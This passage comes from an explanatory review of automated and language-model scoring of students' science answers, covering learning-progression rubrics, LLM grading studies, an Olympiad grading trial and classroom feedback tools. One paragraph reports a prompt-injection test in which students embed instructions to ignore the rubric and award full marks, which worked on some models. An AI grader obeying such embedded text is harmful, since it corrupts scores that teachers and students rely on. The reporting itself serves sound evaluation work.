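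This is the study's best evidence that category scores help, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to the total-trained machine. People had scored every answer by category, so the researchers could have used those scores to find out what kinds of answers the machine usually got wrong, such as those with a vague claim. But they couldn't have seen which element it had missed in a particular answer, because it never scored elements.

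Training on categories can also make the totals more accurate, as Wilson and colleagues found on the argumentation test. The earlier evidence is less clear. *Comparison of Machine Learning Performance Using Analytic and Holistic Coding Approaches* (Jescovitch, Scott and colleagues, 2020) tested the two methods on four physiology questions for undergraduates. It reports similar results on two simpler questions, where the kappas differed by 0.002 and 0.041. On two more complex questions, using categories raised kappa by 0.043 and 0.117. But 0.041 and 0.043 are practically the same, so the evidence that categories help most with complex questions comes mainly from one question.

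Part of the advantage comes from redundancy in the sugar question, where either of two kinds of reasoning is enough for full marks. If a student gives both and the machine misses one, the total is still right. The machine trained on totals made fewer errors, but each was by definition an error in the total.

Redundancy doesn't help a teacher who uses the category scores rather than the total. Almost half of the answers to the sugar question, and about a third of the answers to the gas question, seem to have had at least one category scored incorrectly. A student could get the right total and still be told to work on something they had already done.

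### Weak points in the argument

Tracing an error shows where it is, but not why the machine made it. The category-trained machine was as opaque as the other one, so the explanations based on shared words are educated guesses. Researchers could test them by rewriting answers. For example, if adding "Mary is right" to an answer with a vague claim changed nothing, the error probably didn't come from a failure to identify the characters. Kaldaras and Haudek didn't have the chance to revise the rubrics or questions and score new answers, so their proposed repairs are also untested.

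The second premise, that people can judge each element reliably, is also uncertain. Markers trained until they reached an agreement of 0.8 or had completed three rounds, so agreement in some categories may have stayed below 0.8. Kaldaras and Haudek then used the markers' agreed scores as the standard. Both machines scored the sugar question lower than people did, which Kaldaras and Haudek took as a sign that the machines were inconsistent. They may be right, but comparing machine scores with human scores can't show that the human scores are correct.

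Finding the errors also requires human scores. Kaldaras and Haudek call their method fast and cheap, and it cut the close reading from 19 questions to four, but only after people had scored the answers by category. In routine use, most answers have no human score, so nobody would know which totals to trace. A teacher who has the student's answer could still check each category against it, which is easier than judging whether a total of 2 is fair without the categories.

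If the fourth premise holds, correcting the category scores should also correct the total. Two recent engines, *EssayCBM* and *REC-CBM*, compute a grade only from category scores, and *EssayCBM* (2025) lets a teacher change a category score and see the new grade. In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes on three large sets of answers and essays. Entering wrong category scores lowered grade accuracy by as much as 30 to 45 percentage points, but entering correct ones barely raised it, even though the engine's best accuracy was only 64% to 75%.

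Zhao and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that the grade depends on the categories. But the result is disappointing for anyone hoping to repair wrong grades. One reason may be that the researchers changed the categories where the engine's confidence was highest, and many of those were probably right already. Another is that the original markers graded the answers without these categories, which the researchers added later with the help of two language models. Those grades could depend on things that no category covers. In the argumentation study, the human total came from the categories by definition, so correct categories always gave the correct total. A testing programme that adds categories to an existing holistic exam wouldn't have that guarantee.

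A traceable engine can also be unfair. Wilson and colleagues found that training machines on categories gave better results overall, but on some questions these machines scored English learners and other students differently in a biased way. Category scores should make it easier to find the element responsible, but only if someone compares the groups. Kim and colleagues warn that an interpretable engine can create a false sense of validity when no one audits it.

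Kaldaras and Haudek intended the scores for formative use, to place students on the progression and help teachers decide what to teach next. They acknowledge that some of the machines fell short of the usual performance standards. Their results wouldn't justify using the scores for a graduation test.

### Language models on the same progression

The machines in the 2022 study matched words, and newer models are much better at interpreting what a student means. *Automated Scoring in Learning Progression-Based Assessment* (2025) reports that transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, scored five science questions about as accurately as human raters. The transformers still had trouble with complex scientific terms, unusual symbols, atypical language errors and answers that contradicted themselves.

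*ArguAgent* (Kleiman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses general-purpose language models, with no further training on scored answers, in a system that puts students into discussion groups whose members disagree but argue about equally well. The system scores each written argument on a scale adapted from Osborne's progression. An answer with no relevant claim is at level 0, and an answer with only a claim is at level 1. Adding evidence raises it to level 2, and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim raises it to level 3. Level 4 also requires the student to consider a counterargument or another position.

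Five researchers imitated middle school students in writing 200 answers to the question of whether all objects change shape when they collide. Human coders scored them, and the team kept 179 for comparison with the models. Four coders independently scored a sample, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.817.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did badly at first with a prompt that contained only the rubric. It matched the human level on 42.4% of answers and scored them 0.85 levels too high on average, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.531. Kleiman and colleagues read the answers on which the model and the coders disagreed and found three common errors:

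- The model treated elaboration of a claim as reasoning. This was the most common error.
- It accepted logical statements as a full argument even when the student cited no evidence.
- It filled in steps that the student had left out.

The third is almost the reverse of the problem with the gas question, where the 2022 machine couldn't recognize an implied comparison. A language model can easily recognize one, but it may also give students credit for things they never wrote.

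The researchers then rewrote the prompt. They added rules for what counts as evidence, five scoring principles that the human coders had agreed on while settling their disagreements, and a series of questions for the model to work through. One principle was to judge only what the student had stated explicitly. They tried the new prompt with three models.

| | GPT-4o-mini, rubric only | GPT-4o-mini, new prompt | GPT-5.1, new prompt | GPT-5.2, new prompt |
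|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as people | 42.4% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| Average difference from people, in levels | +0.85 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.531 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.708 |

Kleiman and colleagues attribute 89% of the improvement to the prompt and 11% to the better model, and suggest that schools could save money by using the cheaper model. Those shares apply to kappa but not to the percentage of exact matches, which rose by 8 points with the new prompt and by another 18 with the change from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2. Kappa penalises large errors heavily, and the newer model mainly removed one-level errors. With either model, about one answer in ten was still wrong by two levels or more. One-level errors matter less for forming groups, where the system allows students to differ by one level, than for grading.

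The improvement may also be smaller on new answers, because the researchers seem to have tested the new prompt on answers in which they had found the three error patterns. Still, they used those errors to change the scoring and then measured the result, a step that was missing in 2022.

Level 4 was still difficult. GPT-5.2 and the human coders each placed 22 answers there, but only 14 were the same. The model missed some answers that dealt with a counterargument without announcing it. For example, it gave a 1 to a student who explained that the change of shape is too fast and too small to see, which answers the objection that nobody sees it happen. On reflection, the researchers thought the model might have followed the written rubric more faithfully than the human coders had. The model also gave a 4 to answers that merely hedged, with phrases such as "it depends on the definition".

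Human coders also found this boundary hard to judge. When at least one coder gave an answer a 4, all the coders agreed only 37% of the time. A better language model can't fix that by itself, because there is no stable human judgement for it to match. The rubric would need a clearer rule for when a qualification counts as considering another position.

So language models have largely overcome the 2022 machines' dependence on familiar wording and large sets of scored answers, but ArguAgent is less traceable in one respect, because it gives each answer a single level. The levels build on each other, so if the model gives a 2 where people give a 3, that suggests it missed the reasoning. But the level alone can't show that a student reasoned well without citing evidence. The model also highlights the parts of the answer that it labels as claim, evidence, reasoning and rebuttal. A teacher can check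 those highlights against the text, but correcting one would not automatically correct the score, because no fixed rule computes the level from them.

Students wrote none of the 200 answers, and all of the answers were about one topic. Real students may express themselves in ways the researchers didn't think of, and the earlier machines had the most trouble with such unexpected wording. Kleiman and colleagues planned to try the system in classrooms in spring 2026, and they advise against using it for grades without much stronger validation and human oversight.

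## Language models as graders of science and physics answers

ArguAgent needs a rubric and a carefully worded prompt but no training answers, and many recent grading studies take the same approach. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, for example, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) told their model that it was an impartial middle school science educator. They asked it to write a short explanation and then give one of three ratings in a fixed format, so that a program could extract the rating.

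Researchers call a prompt with no scored examples zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several few-shot. They can set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The number of examples, the temperature, and small differences in the wording of the instructions can all change the scores.

### Why a stated reason may not explain a score

Researchers often ask the model to justify its score. When Casabianca and colleagues compared GPT-4 with e-rater, they asked GPT-4 to give three short reasons for each score. Experts judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed, so a student who asked for an explanation would have received a misleading one in about a third of those cases.

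Even if a model's stated reason is accurate, it may not have influenced the score. A language model produces text in order, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. The ETS prompt asked for the score first, so the reasons couldn't have influenced it. Asking for the explanation first, as Wu and colleagues did, allows the score to depend on the explanation, but other features of the answer can still affect both. Suppose a model gives a badly spelled answer a 1 and writes that the link between heat and motion is unclear. A teacher might agree, but if the same answer gets a 2 once someone corrects the spelling, the stated reason left out something that affected the score.

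Kim and colleagues don't accept a model's written explanations as interpretable scoring. They cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) checks whether models' reasons resemble those of human markers, but a resemblance can't show that those reasons determined the score, because a model can write what a good marker would write however it reached the score.

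A teacher can still check the model's reasons against the student's answer. If the model writes that the student never mentioned temperature, for example, the teacher can read the answer to see whether that's true.

### Shortcuts in the model's own rubrics

Wu and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, write scoring rubrics to study how it grades. They used 12 science questions for American middle school students, mostly on physics, each with an analytic rubric written by experts. Mixtral wrote its own analytic rubric for each question. Depending on the version of the experiment, they also gave it experts' rubrics for other questions, the holistic rubric for the same question, or up to five graded student answers. They measured how closely Mixtral's rules matched the experts' rules in meaning, then had it grade 100 answers to each question with each rubric.

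| Analytic rubric used for grading | Match with experts' rules (F1) | Grades that matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Written by experts | 1.00 | 50% |
| Written by Mixtral after seeing 1 other rubric | 0.58 | 49% |
| After seeing 11 other rubrics | 0.66 | 49% |
| After seeing 11 other rubrics and the holistic rubric | 0.75 | 55% |
| After seeing 11 other rubrics and graded answers | 0.35 | 48% |

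Mixtral wrote much worse rubrics when it was given graded answers. For a question that asked students to explain how heating water changes the movement of its molecules, it wrote good rules without graded answers. With them, it wrote rules such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", where "model" means the student's own explanation. A student could satisfy that rule without knowing that the molecules speed up.

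Yet the accuracy of the grades fell by only one percentage point. Wu and colleagues point out that students who use the right keywords have probably explained the science correctly too. Keywords are therefore a fairly good guide to understanding until students learn that keywords earn marks, because they can then write the keywords without the explanation. The score left out most of the construct even before students learned this, and human-machine agreement would not have revealed the omission.

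In University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a related fault called "over-inferring". When a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model gives credit for knowing that the particles move faster. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (2024) reports that a model sometimes took the word "because" as a sign of reasoning. The human scores weren't perfect either, since a researcher who reviewed the study's 22 disagreements sided with the model in three.

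Wu and colleagues conclude that good analytic rubrics make the grades more accurate. Having a rubric did help. Without one, Mixtral did about as well as guessing, which would be right about a third of the time on most tasks because they had three levels and the researchers had chosen answers spread evenly across them. The evidence that a better rubric helps is weaker. Accuracy with the five rubrics ranged only from 48% to 55%, while for any one rubric it typically varied by 9 to 13 points from question to question. With 12 questions, it is hard to tell whether Mixtral's best rubrics were really better than the experts'.

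A rubric that a model writes on request may not describe how it grades, just as its stated reasons may not. The researchers don't discuss this weakness in their method. Mixtral is also several generations old, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well current models grade. The warning about graded examples may still hold, and a 2026 physics study found something similar.

### Do more detailed rubrics help?

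Researchers have also put rubrics based on learning progressions into prompts. *GenAI-Enhanced Automated Scoring of Scientific Explanation Open-Ended Responses Using Learning Progression Rubrics*, presented at AERA's meeting in April 2026, compared holistic and analytic rubrics under different prompting strategies. In preliminary results for one question, the holistic rubric with a few scored examples reached a quadratic weighted kappa above 0.65. Results for the analytic rubric varied across components of the explanation.

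Other studies differ on whether finer rubrics help. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used Qwen 2.5-72B to grade short science answers. The model agreed well with experts on two-way judgements but less well as the rubrics became finer. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), which covers graduate students writing in a second language, reports that agreement with people tended to be higher when models scored each criterion separately.

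These findings are compatible because a rubric can be made more detailed either by adding levels, which makes each judgement harder, or by dividing the answer into more parts, which may make each judgement easier. Dividing the answer also shows which parts the model scores badly. On the charged carts question, for instance, the machine did well on most categories and very badly on the two rarest. A holistic score would have combined these results into one respectable figure. So the uneven analytic results in the AERA study don't show that a holistic rubric is better for teaching, because a teacher who knows which components are scored unreliably can check those by hand.

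Context may also matter. *Automated Scoring in Learning Progression-Based Assessment* reports that its trained transformers scored answers better when the researchers put a description of the question before each one.

### Extracting the ideas before scoring them

A model given an analytic rubric in its prompt may still not apply it category by category. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work into two steps. First, a language model reads the answer and fills in a fixed form with the components that the rubric requires. Then a second call to the model assigns the score, using the form, the rubric and the original answer.

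One question asks which plastic stretched most in an experiment and how the experiment could be improved. A valid conclusion earns a 3 with two improvements and a 2 with one. A student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating what kind of plastic it was and how much weight hung on each clamp. The form listed a valid conclusion and one improvement, stating the weight, so the answer got a 2. A teacher can immediately see from the form that the score depends on whether naming the plastic counts as an improvement.

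The researchers compared AutoSCORE with asking the same model for a score directly. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for the two larger models they tested.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, AutoSCORE | Llama 70B, direct | Llama 70B, AutoSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

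AutoSCORE helped most on English answers and essays, whose rubrics have the most components. The biology rubric mostly involves counting key points. The models could already do this without a form, so mistakes in the form could outweigh any benefit. AutoSCORE also takes longer to score each answer.

The form itself contains many errors. Two annotators checked 258 science answers and found that the form was right about the conclusion in 90% of cases, but right about the number of improvements to the experiment's design, which directly affects the score, in only 72%.

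The audit trail also has a gap, because the score doesn't have to follow from the form. The scoring step receives the original answer as well as the form, so that it can correct mistakes in the form. This probably improves accuracy, but a teacher who corrects an entry can't work out the new score without running the model again.

Kim and colleagues' engine, AnalyticScore, avoids this because its score is a weighted sum based on the statements found in an answer. A language model labels each statement 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase of it, 1 for a partial paraphrase and 0 for none, and repeats this until one label has come up three times. The engine discards any reasoning the model writes. Each label has a weight fitted to human scores, and fixed thresholds turn the total into a score.

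One question asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. Suppose that a direct paraphrase of "pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant" has a weight of 1.2 and a partial one 0.5, that "pythons eat many kinds of animal" has a weight of 0.9, and that an answer needs a total of 1.0 to score 1 and 2.0 to score 2. An answer that makes both statements fully gets 2.1 and scores 2. If a teacher decides that the first statement is only partly there, the total falls to 1.4 and the score to 1. The teacher can do this with a pencil. (The weights and thresholds here are invented.)

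On average, AnalyticScore's agreement with human scores is slightly lower than that of the best opaque models, but the gap varies by subject. Its kappa was 0.04 lower in science (0.78 against 0.82) and 0.09 lower on questions about literature (0.60 against 0.69). Its average of 0.72 was still higher than the 0.63 of GPT-4.1 prompted with a rubric and scored examples. A testing programme that already has human scores for a question could therefore make its scoring more accurate and easier to trace by switching from simple prompting to this kind of engine. The kappa between two human markers was 0.88, well above that of any of the machines.

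The labels still come from an opaque model, and it is much less accurate on partial paraphrases than on direct ones. Seven people labelled a sample of answers. On science questions, GPT-4.1-mini's F1 score against their majority label was 0.83 for direct paraphrases and about 0.2 for partial ones. The people also disagreed with each other fairly often.

Interpretable scoring engines are rare. Kim and colleagues note that in a 2023 American government contest to score maths answers, no entry met the organisers' criteria for interpretability, although several were nearly as accurate as human scorers.

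### Handwritten physics and partial credit

Physics exams add handwriting, equations and diagrams, and scores depend heavily on how much credit graders give partly correct solutions. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, collected 20 handwritten answers to a university physics exam question about a stone thrown from the top of a library. Four instructors and GPT-4o scored ten of the answers with a rubric that rated six skills across the whole solution, and the other ten with a checklist that gave points for specific steps in each part.

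The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect. With the first rubric, it was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 when GPT-4o was added as a fifth marker, but only 0.28 among the instructors for the three answers in the middle of the range. With the checklist, the instructors reached 0.94 overall and 0.89 for middling answers, which suggests that a vague rubric had caused much of their disagreement. The groups are tiny, and different students wrote the two sets of answers, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement.

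When GPT-4o had the checklist but no scored example, its scores still agreed well with the instructors', and overall agreement stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. When the researchers added one example, an answer with full marks, agreement on middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 points, on a scale where the best answers got 20, while GPT-4o's averages at different temperatures were between 3 and 6. Another student got about 7 points from the instructors and between 12 and 16 from GPT-4o.

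Overall agreement hid much of this. With the example in the prompt, it was still 0.92 at the highest temperature, partly because it describes the average of all five markers, where four sensible markers can offset an erratic one. Scored examples had helped with the holistic rubric in the AERA study, so their effect seems hard to predict. Tang and colleagues used only one example, an answer with full marks, which gave GPT-4o no guidance on partial credit. Examples from the middle of the score range might have worked better.

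### Would a machine choose the same students?

The best evidence on newer models and real selection decisions comes from India's Physics Olympiad programme. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, grade 520 handwritten scripts by 416 people. The scripts came from three sources:

- A national theory exam taken by 350 students, of whom about 35 to 40 normally go on to a final camp.
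- The final camp in another year, where 26 students took two theory and three experimental papers. The best five form the national team.
- A university exam in quantum mechanics taken by 40 students.

The official results were already out, so the AI scores affected nobody. GPT-5.5 graded with the examiners' detailed rubrics, which covered partial credit, common errors and alternative solutions. The researchers examined the disagreements, revised the instructions and had it grade everything again. Correlations between its total scores and the official ones ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and from 0.93 to 0.96 in the second.

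At the final camp, GPT-5.5 chose the same five students as the examiners in both rounds but ranked them differently. On the university exam, the grades from its second-round scores matched the official ones for 34 of the 40 students and were one grade off for the other six.

GPT-5.5 agreed less closely with the examiners on the national exam. Its top 40 included 31 of the examiners' top 40, so selecting students for the camp by its scores would have given nine of the 40 places to different students. With 50 places, ten would have gone to different students. With a cut-off at 40, 332 of the 350 students (95%) would have had the same result, but that figure includes many who were nowhere near selection.

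A small invented example shows how a high correlation can go with changed decisions. Ten students compete for four places.

| Student | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 90 | 84 | 78 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 62 | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| AI score | 91 | 83 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 72 | 61 | 56 | 46 | 41 |

The examiners' and the AI's scores for each student differ by at most three points, and the correlation is above 0.99. Still, the examiners select A, B, C and D, while the AI picks F instead of D. The correlation is high because the students' scores range from 40 to 90, which makes it easy to tell A from J. But the last of the four places depends on telling apart D, E and F, who are two points apart.

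The Olympiad result is about what this reasoning predicts. If scores follow a bell curve and two markers' scores correlate at 0.95, their top 40 out of 350 will differ by eight or nine students. Reducing that to four would require a correlation of about 0.99. So the nine changes don't point to a special weakness at the top of the range. The result also shows why the usual agreement statistics are a poor basis for approving an engine for selection. Between the two rounds, the average gap between AI and official scores on this exam fell from 7.1% to 4.8% of the maximum, yet GPT-5.5 identified 31 of the top 40 both times.

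A second panel of human examiners would probably have changed some of the 40 places too, but nobody regraded the scripts independently, so Pathak and colleagues can't tell us how many. It therefore isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 selects students less well than a new group of examiners would, or about as well. In practice, it can help to rank students on several papers, as the camp did with five, because errors on one paper can partly cancel out those on another.

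### What GPT-5.5 got wrong

Partial credit was again the hardest to score. In the second round, GPT-5.5 matched the official score exactly on 70% of 7,058 question parts, but on only 33% of those that examiners had given partial credit. It also tended to award too many marks. On written explanations of concepts, the excess averaged 13% of the available marks in the first round, and revised instructions reduced it to 4%.

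The revisions were often simple. One question in the quantum mechanics exam asked for a diagram of a rotation. The original rubric offered one point for a "correct diagram with all symbols explained" and two for the mathematics. A student drew a circuit instead, and GPT-5.5 awarded two points out of three. The researchers then assigned points to each required element, such as the axis labels, and GPT-5.5 gave the student half a point, the same as the examiners. On this question, exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that they revised the instructions after seeing errors on these same scripts, so the gains need to be confirmed on a new exam.

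A testing programme can't assume that a new model will mark too generously or too harshly. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) also reports generous marking, but in the ETS test described earlier, GPT-4o scored school essays almost a point too low.

GPT-5.5 also labelled its confidence in each score, and its confident scores were much more accurate. If examiners at the final camp had accepted every confident score that it hadn't flagged for review, 1,724 question parts would have gone unchecked. For 87 of these (about 5%), its score was more than one point away from the official score. The labels can help examiners decide what to check first, but they can't replace checking. Pathak and colleagues recommend using AI as a second reader or audit tool under the examiners' control. This would still save some work, since marking the national exam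 usually takes about 20 people two and a half days.

### The evidence a testing programme would need

Casabianca and colleagues set out what a testing programme should show before it uses generative AI for high-stakes scores. The table compares some of their requirements with those for an engine such as e-rater.

| Question | Engine with designed features | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
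| Does the score reflect the construct? | Experts review the features and their weights | Testers justify the choice of model and document the prompt and examples. Experts review scores and stated reasons |
| Does it match human judgement? | Testers compare it with the human scores it predicts | Testers need enough human scores to make the comparison, at first and during use |
| Does the same answer always get the same score? | Yes, the formula guarantees it | Testers rescore the same answers over time and report how the variation affects reliability |
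| Is it fair? | Testers compare groups and check how features work for each | Testers compare groups and also report on the model's original training data and known biases |

Prompted language models need more validity evidence than older scoring engines, partly because their scores aren't automatically linked to those of human markers. An older engine is built to predict human scores, so evidence that the markers applied the rubric well also supports the engine's scores. That evidence doesn't support a prompted model's scores unless someone trains the model on human scores or compares its scores with them.

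Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave the same response different scores, even at temperature zero. Companies also update or withdraw models, so a version that a programme validates in spring could be unavailable by autumn. Running a model on its own computers gives the programme more control, though Casabianca and colleagues still advise regular monitoring.

Students can also write instructions to the model in their answers, such as to ignore the rubric and award full marks. Casabianca and colleagues tried this, and it worked on only some models. E-rater only measures features of the text, so it can't follow such an instruction.

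In their own prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. That criterion isn't in any rubric, and a teacher could be frustrated by bad spelling in a well-argued essay. Documentation matters because it lets others object to instructions like this one, as anyone can here because the researchers published the prompt.

High agreement with human markers doesn't remove the need for this evidence. On 123 TOEFL responses, the average of the e-rater and GPT-4 scores correlated at 0.84 with a human marker's scores, whereas two human markers' scores correlated at only 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the scores agree for appropriate reasons. They had not tested whether GPT-4's scores were stable over time or fair to different groups, and they concluded that their evidence was too weak to justify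 using GPT-4's scores alone. They also warn that collecting the evidence could use up much of what a programme hopes to save.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) has three models each score 996 science answers three times, a good design for separating a model's inconsistency from differences in strictness between models. Having models check each other can save money, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the study of graduate students' writing, models agreed with each other much more than with people, so they may well share the same mistakes.

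The most worrying gap in the research is on fairness. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how two models graded answers written in informal or non-native English. The wording made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming but lowered them for essays. Both models were poor graders in general, with correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34 with human scores, so better models may be fairer. Written explanations in science fall between a maths solution and an essay, and the Olympiad study doesn't compare candidates by language or background.

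## Using automated scores to guide learning

Many developers of science-scoring engines want the scores to help students learn. Kaldaras and Haudek, for example, meant their argumentation scores to help teachers decide what to teach next. An accurate score doesn't do this by itself. If a student reaches level 1 on the charged carts question, a teacher still has to find out whether the student reasons the same way on other questions, choose a lesson that suits that level, and find the time to teach it. Somebody also has to check whether students learn more as a result.

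### What guidance needs besides a score

One answer is a weak basis for placing a student at a level. Suppose a student is at either level 1 or level 2, and a single question gives the right level 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority result from three questions will be right 78% of the time, and from five questions 84%. But more questions won't help if a scoring engine keeps misscoring a student's wording. Some critics of learning progressions also doubt that a student has a single level.

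A student's level should also suggest a next step. *Promoting Agency Among Upper Elementary School Teachers and Students* (2025), which describes a scoring engine for primary school science, argues that scores and feedback should both match a level of a progression, so that teachers and students can decide what support would help the student reach the next level. A student at level 1 on the carts question can explain why the carts move apart but not why they stop, so a teacher might ask that student to compare how hard two charged balloons push each other at different distances.

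In their 2024 paper on learning progressions and AI, Kaldaras and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. Researchers develop a progression and questions to go with it, and test both against students' answers.
2. An engine scores students' answers to find their levels.
3. Students and teachers receive feedback that fits those levels.
4. Teachers and students use the feedback, and students learn more.

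The last stage concerns consequential validity. Kaldaras and colleagues want developers to set out a theory of action describing how teachers should use the progression, and then show that students learn more when teachers use it that way. Close agreement between human and machine scores is evidence only for the second stage.

In 2024 they knew of no complete example of AI being used both to validate a progression and to put it into practice, and there still doesn't seem to be one. The closest candidate is a project they describe in the same paper, on the progression behind the carts question. CADRE's *Evaluating Effects of Automatic Feedback Aligned to a Learning Progression*, a page from a network of American science education projects, explains that the researchers are putting their tool for scoring explanations and drawings into a web portal to find out how automatic feedback affects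 students' progress through the levels. Establishing principles for effective feedback was still one of the aims listed on the project's 2025 poster.

### Turning scores into messages

HASbot, a feedback system from the Concord Consortium (an American developer of educational technology) and ETS, is older and has produced results from classrooms. It is part of an online course unit about whether there will be enough fresh water. The unit has eight argumentation tasks, and *Use of automated scoring and feedback in online interactive earth science tasks* describes their four-part format. Students make a claim, explain how the data support it, rate how certain they are, and give reasons for that rating.

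An ETS engine scores the explanation and the reasons for uncertainty as soon as the student submits them. HASbot shows the score on a coloured bar with a message underneath. A student who made a claim without citing data might see advice to look at the graph again. The student can then revise and resubmit, while the teacher follows the whole class on a dashboard.

The engine was fairly accurate. Lee, McNamara and colleagues' *Computerized Text Analysis*, a set of 2019 conference papers, reports that the engine's quadratic weighted kappa with human scores averaged 0.84 for explanations and 0.87 for uncertainty. Between two human scorers, the average was 0.93 for both. The weakest result was 0.70, for explanations on one task.

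Lee, Pallant and colleagues (2019), in *Automated text scoring and real-time adjustable feedback*, tested HASbot with 343 middle and high school students taught by nine teachers in seven states. The students took a separate test of scientific argumentation before and after the unit, and their scores rose by 1.52 standard deviations. This very large gain includes everything students learned between the two tests, from the unit and their teachers as well as from HASbot.

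Students who used HASbot more also did better on the final test, after the researchers controlled for gender, English learner status and previous experience with computers. This is slightly better evidence that the feedback helped, although keen students probably both revise more and learn more.

Videos of 14 groups showed that HASbot helped students work out what information to include and how to write about uncertainty, and that they found a friendly robot character motivating. However, some had trouble understanding the messages, and others got annoyed when they revised an answer and saw the same message again. Scores that were too high were also a problem, because a student who seems to have done well has little reason to revise.

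Sometimes a student's argument is weak because the data are poor. In three of the tasks, students run a groundwater simulation and write about the results, so a student who ran it badly can't fix the argument by rewording it. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Automated Feedback*, Lee, Gweon and colleagues (2021) compared 164 students who got feedback only on their arguments with 179 who also got feedback on how they had used the simulation. These groups add up to 343, so they are probably the students from the 2019 study. Of the students who got the extra feedback, 36% went back to the simulation, compared with 5% of the others. On two of the three tasks, students who then used the simulation better were also more likely to improve their arguments. But only 49% of students in each group revised their arguments.

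More students revised in a similar unit on climate change, which Zhu, Liu and Lee (2020) studied in *The Effect of Automated Feedback on Revision Behavior and Learning Gains*. About 77% revised after getting feedback, and each revision was associated with an average rise of 0.55 points in the final score. Task-specific feedback worked better than generic feedback, and students with higher scores revised more.

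That pattern is worrying because the students who most need help may be the least likely to use it. Cang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisions in Scientific Explanations Using Automated Feedback*, suggest two reasons from earlier research. Some students ignore a computer's advice because they don't understand or trust it, and others don't know enough science to act on it. A message such as "explain why the force gets weaker" is of little use to a student who doesn't know that the force gets weaker.

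Students who do revise often add a sentence at the end without rethinking the rest. Libby Gerard and Marcia Linn, who contributed to the same 2019 conference session, built a tool to address this. Students labeled the weak points of an essay, either their own or a fictional classmate's, and then revised their own. Nearly 90% of students revised, and they improved on a new question about how a volcano formed. Gains were similar whichever essay students labeled. Since every student used the tool, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from it.

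### Scoring what students do

HASbot mostly works from finished text. Inq-ITS, a set of virtual science labs for middle schools, also scores how students investigate. According to its *Teacher Guide Investigate Labs*, Inq-ITS automatically assesses how students collect data as well as the claims and reports they write.

Its designers used evidence-centred design. *Digital Assessment Environments for Scientific Inquiry Practices* describes how they first watched students experiment with balls and a ramp while thinking aloud. The students were fairly good at stating a hypothesis, but many changed several variables at once when testing it. They also struggled to record results in a table. The designers regarded this as a skill with tables and graphs, separate from scientific inquiry, so the virtual labs fill in the table automatically to remove a source of construct-irrelevant difficulty.

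Suppose a student wants to know whether a ball rolls further from a steeper ramp, and the software logs every run. If the student always changes the steepness and the surface together, no pair of runs isolates the effect of steepness, and the software can score the skill of testing one variable at a time as 0. Comparing only consecutive runs isn't enough, because students often do other runs between the two that belong together.

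A virtual tutor called Rex then offers help, which becomes more direct if the student keeps having trouble. Rex first reminds the student of their goal, then explains the steps, then the idea behind them, and finally tells the student exactly what to do. A student who needed this help gets an adjusted score, since following instructions isn't the same as designing an experiment alone.

Scoring students' actions avoids many of the problems with unusual wording and catches things that a written report can hide. In one group of Inq-ITS users, more than half of the students' writing didn't match what they had done in the lab. But actions are incomplete evidence too, because a student can run a controlled experiment without being able to explain what it showed.

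*Real-Time AI-Driven Assessment and Scaffolding that Improves Students' Mathematical Modeling* (Adair, Pedro and colleagues, 2023) reports that students who got help with a skill in one lab improved on that skill in the next, which covered the same topic in a different scenario. On its own, this is weak evidence that the help worked. Students got help because they had done badly, and people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. Randomly withholding help from some of the students who needed it would provide stronger evidence.

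Inq-ITS's *What makes Rex great?* cites randomised studies and a 2019 paper as evidence that students transfer what they learn to other topics even after 180 days. The 2019 study followed 108 sixth graders for nearly six months. Their hypotheses, data collection and use of evidence improved as they completed more activities, and long breaks reduced their scores only slightly. However, the study had no control group, and its researchers acknowledged that ordinary science lessons between the labs could have affected the results. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to Rex.

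### When the same engine gives the feedback and scores the revision

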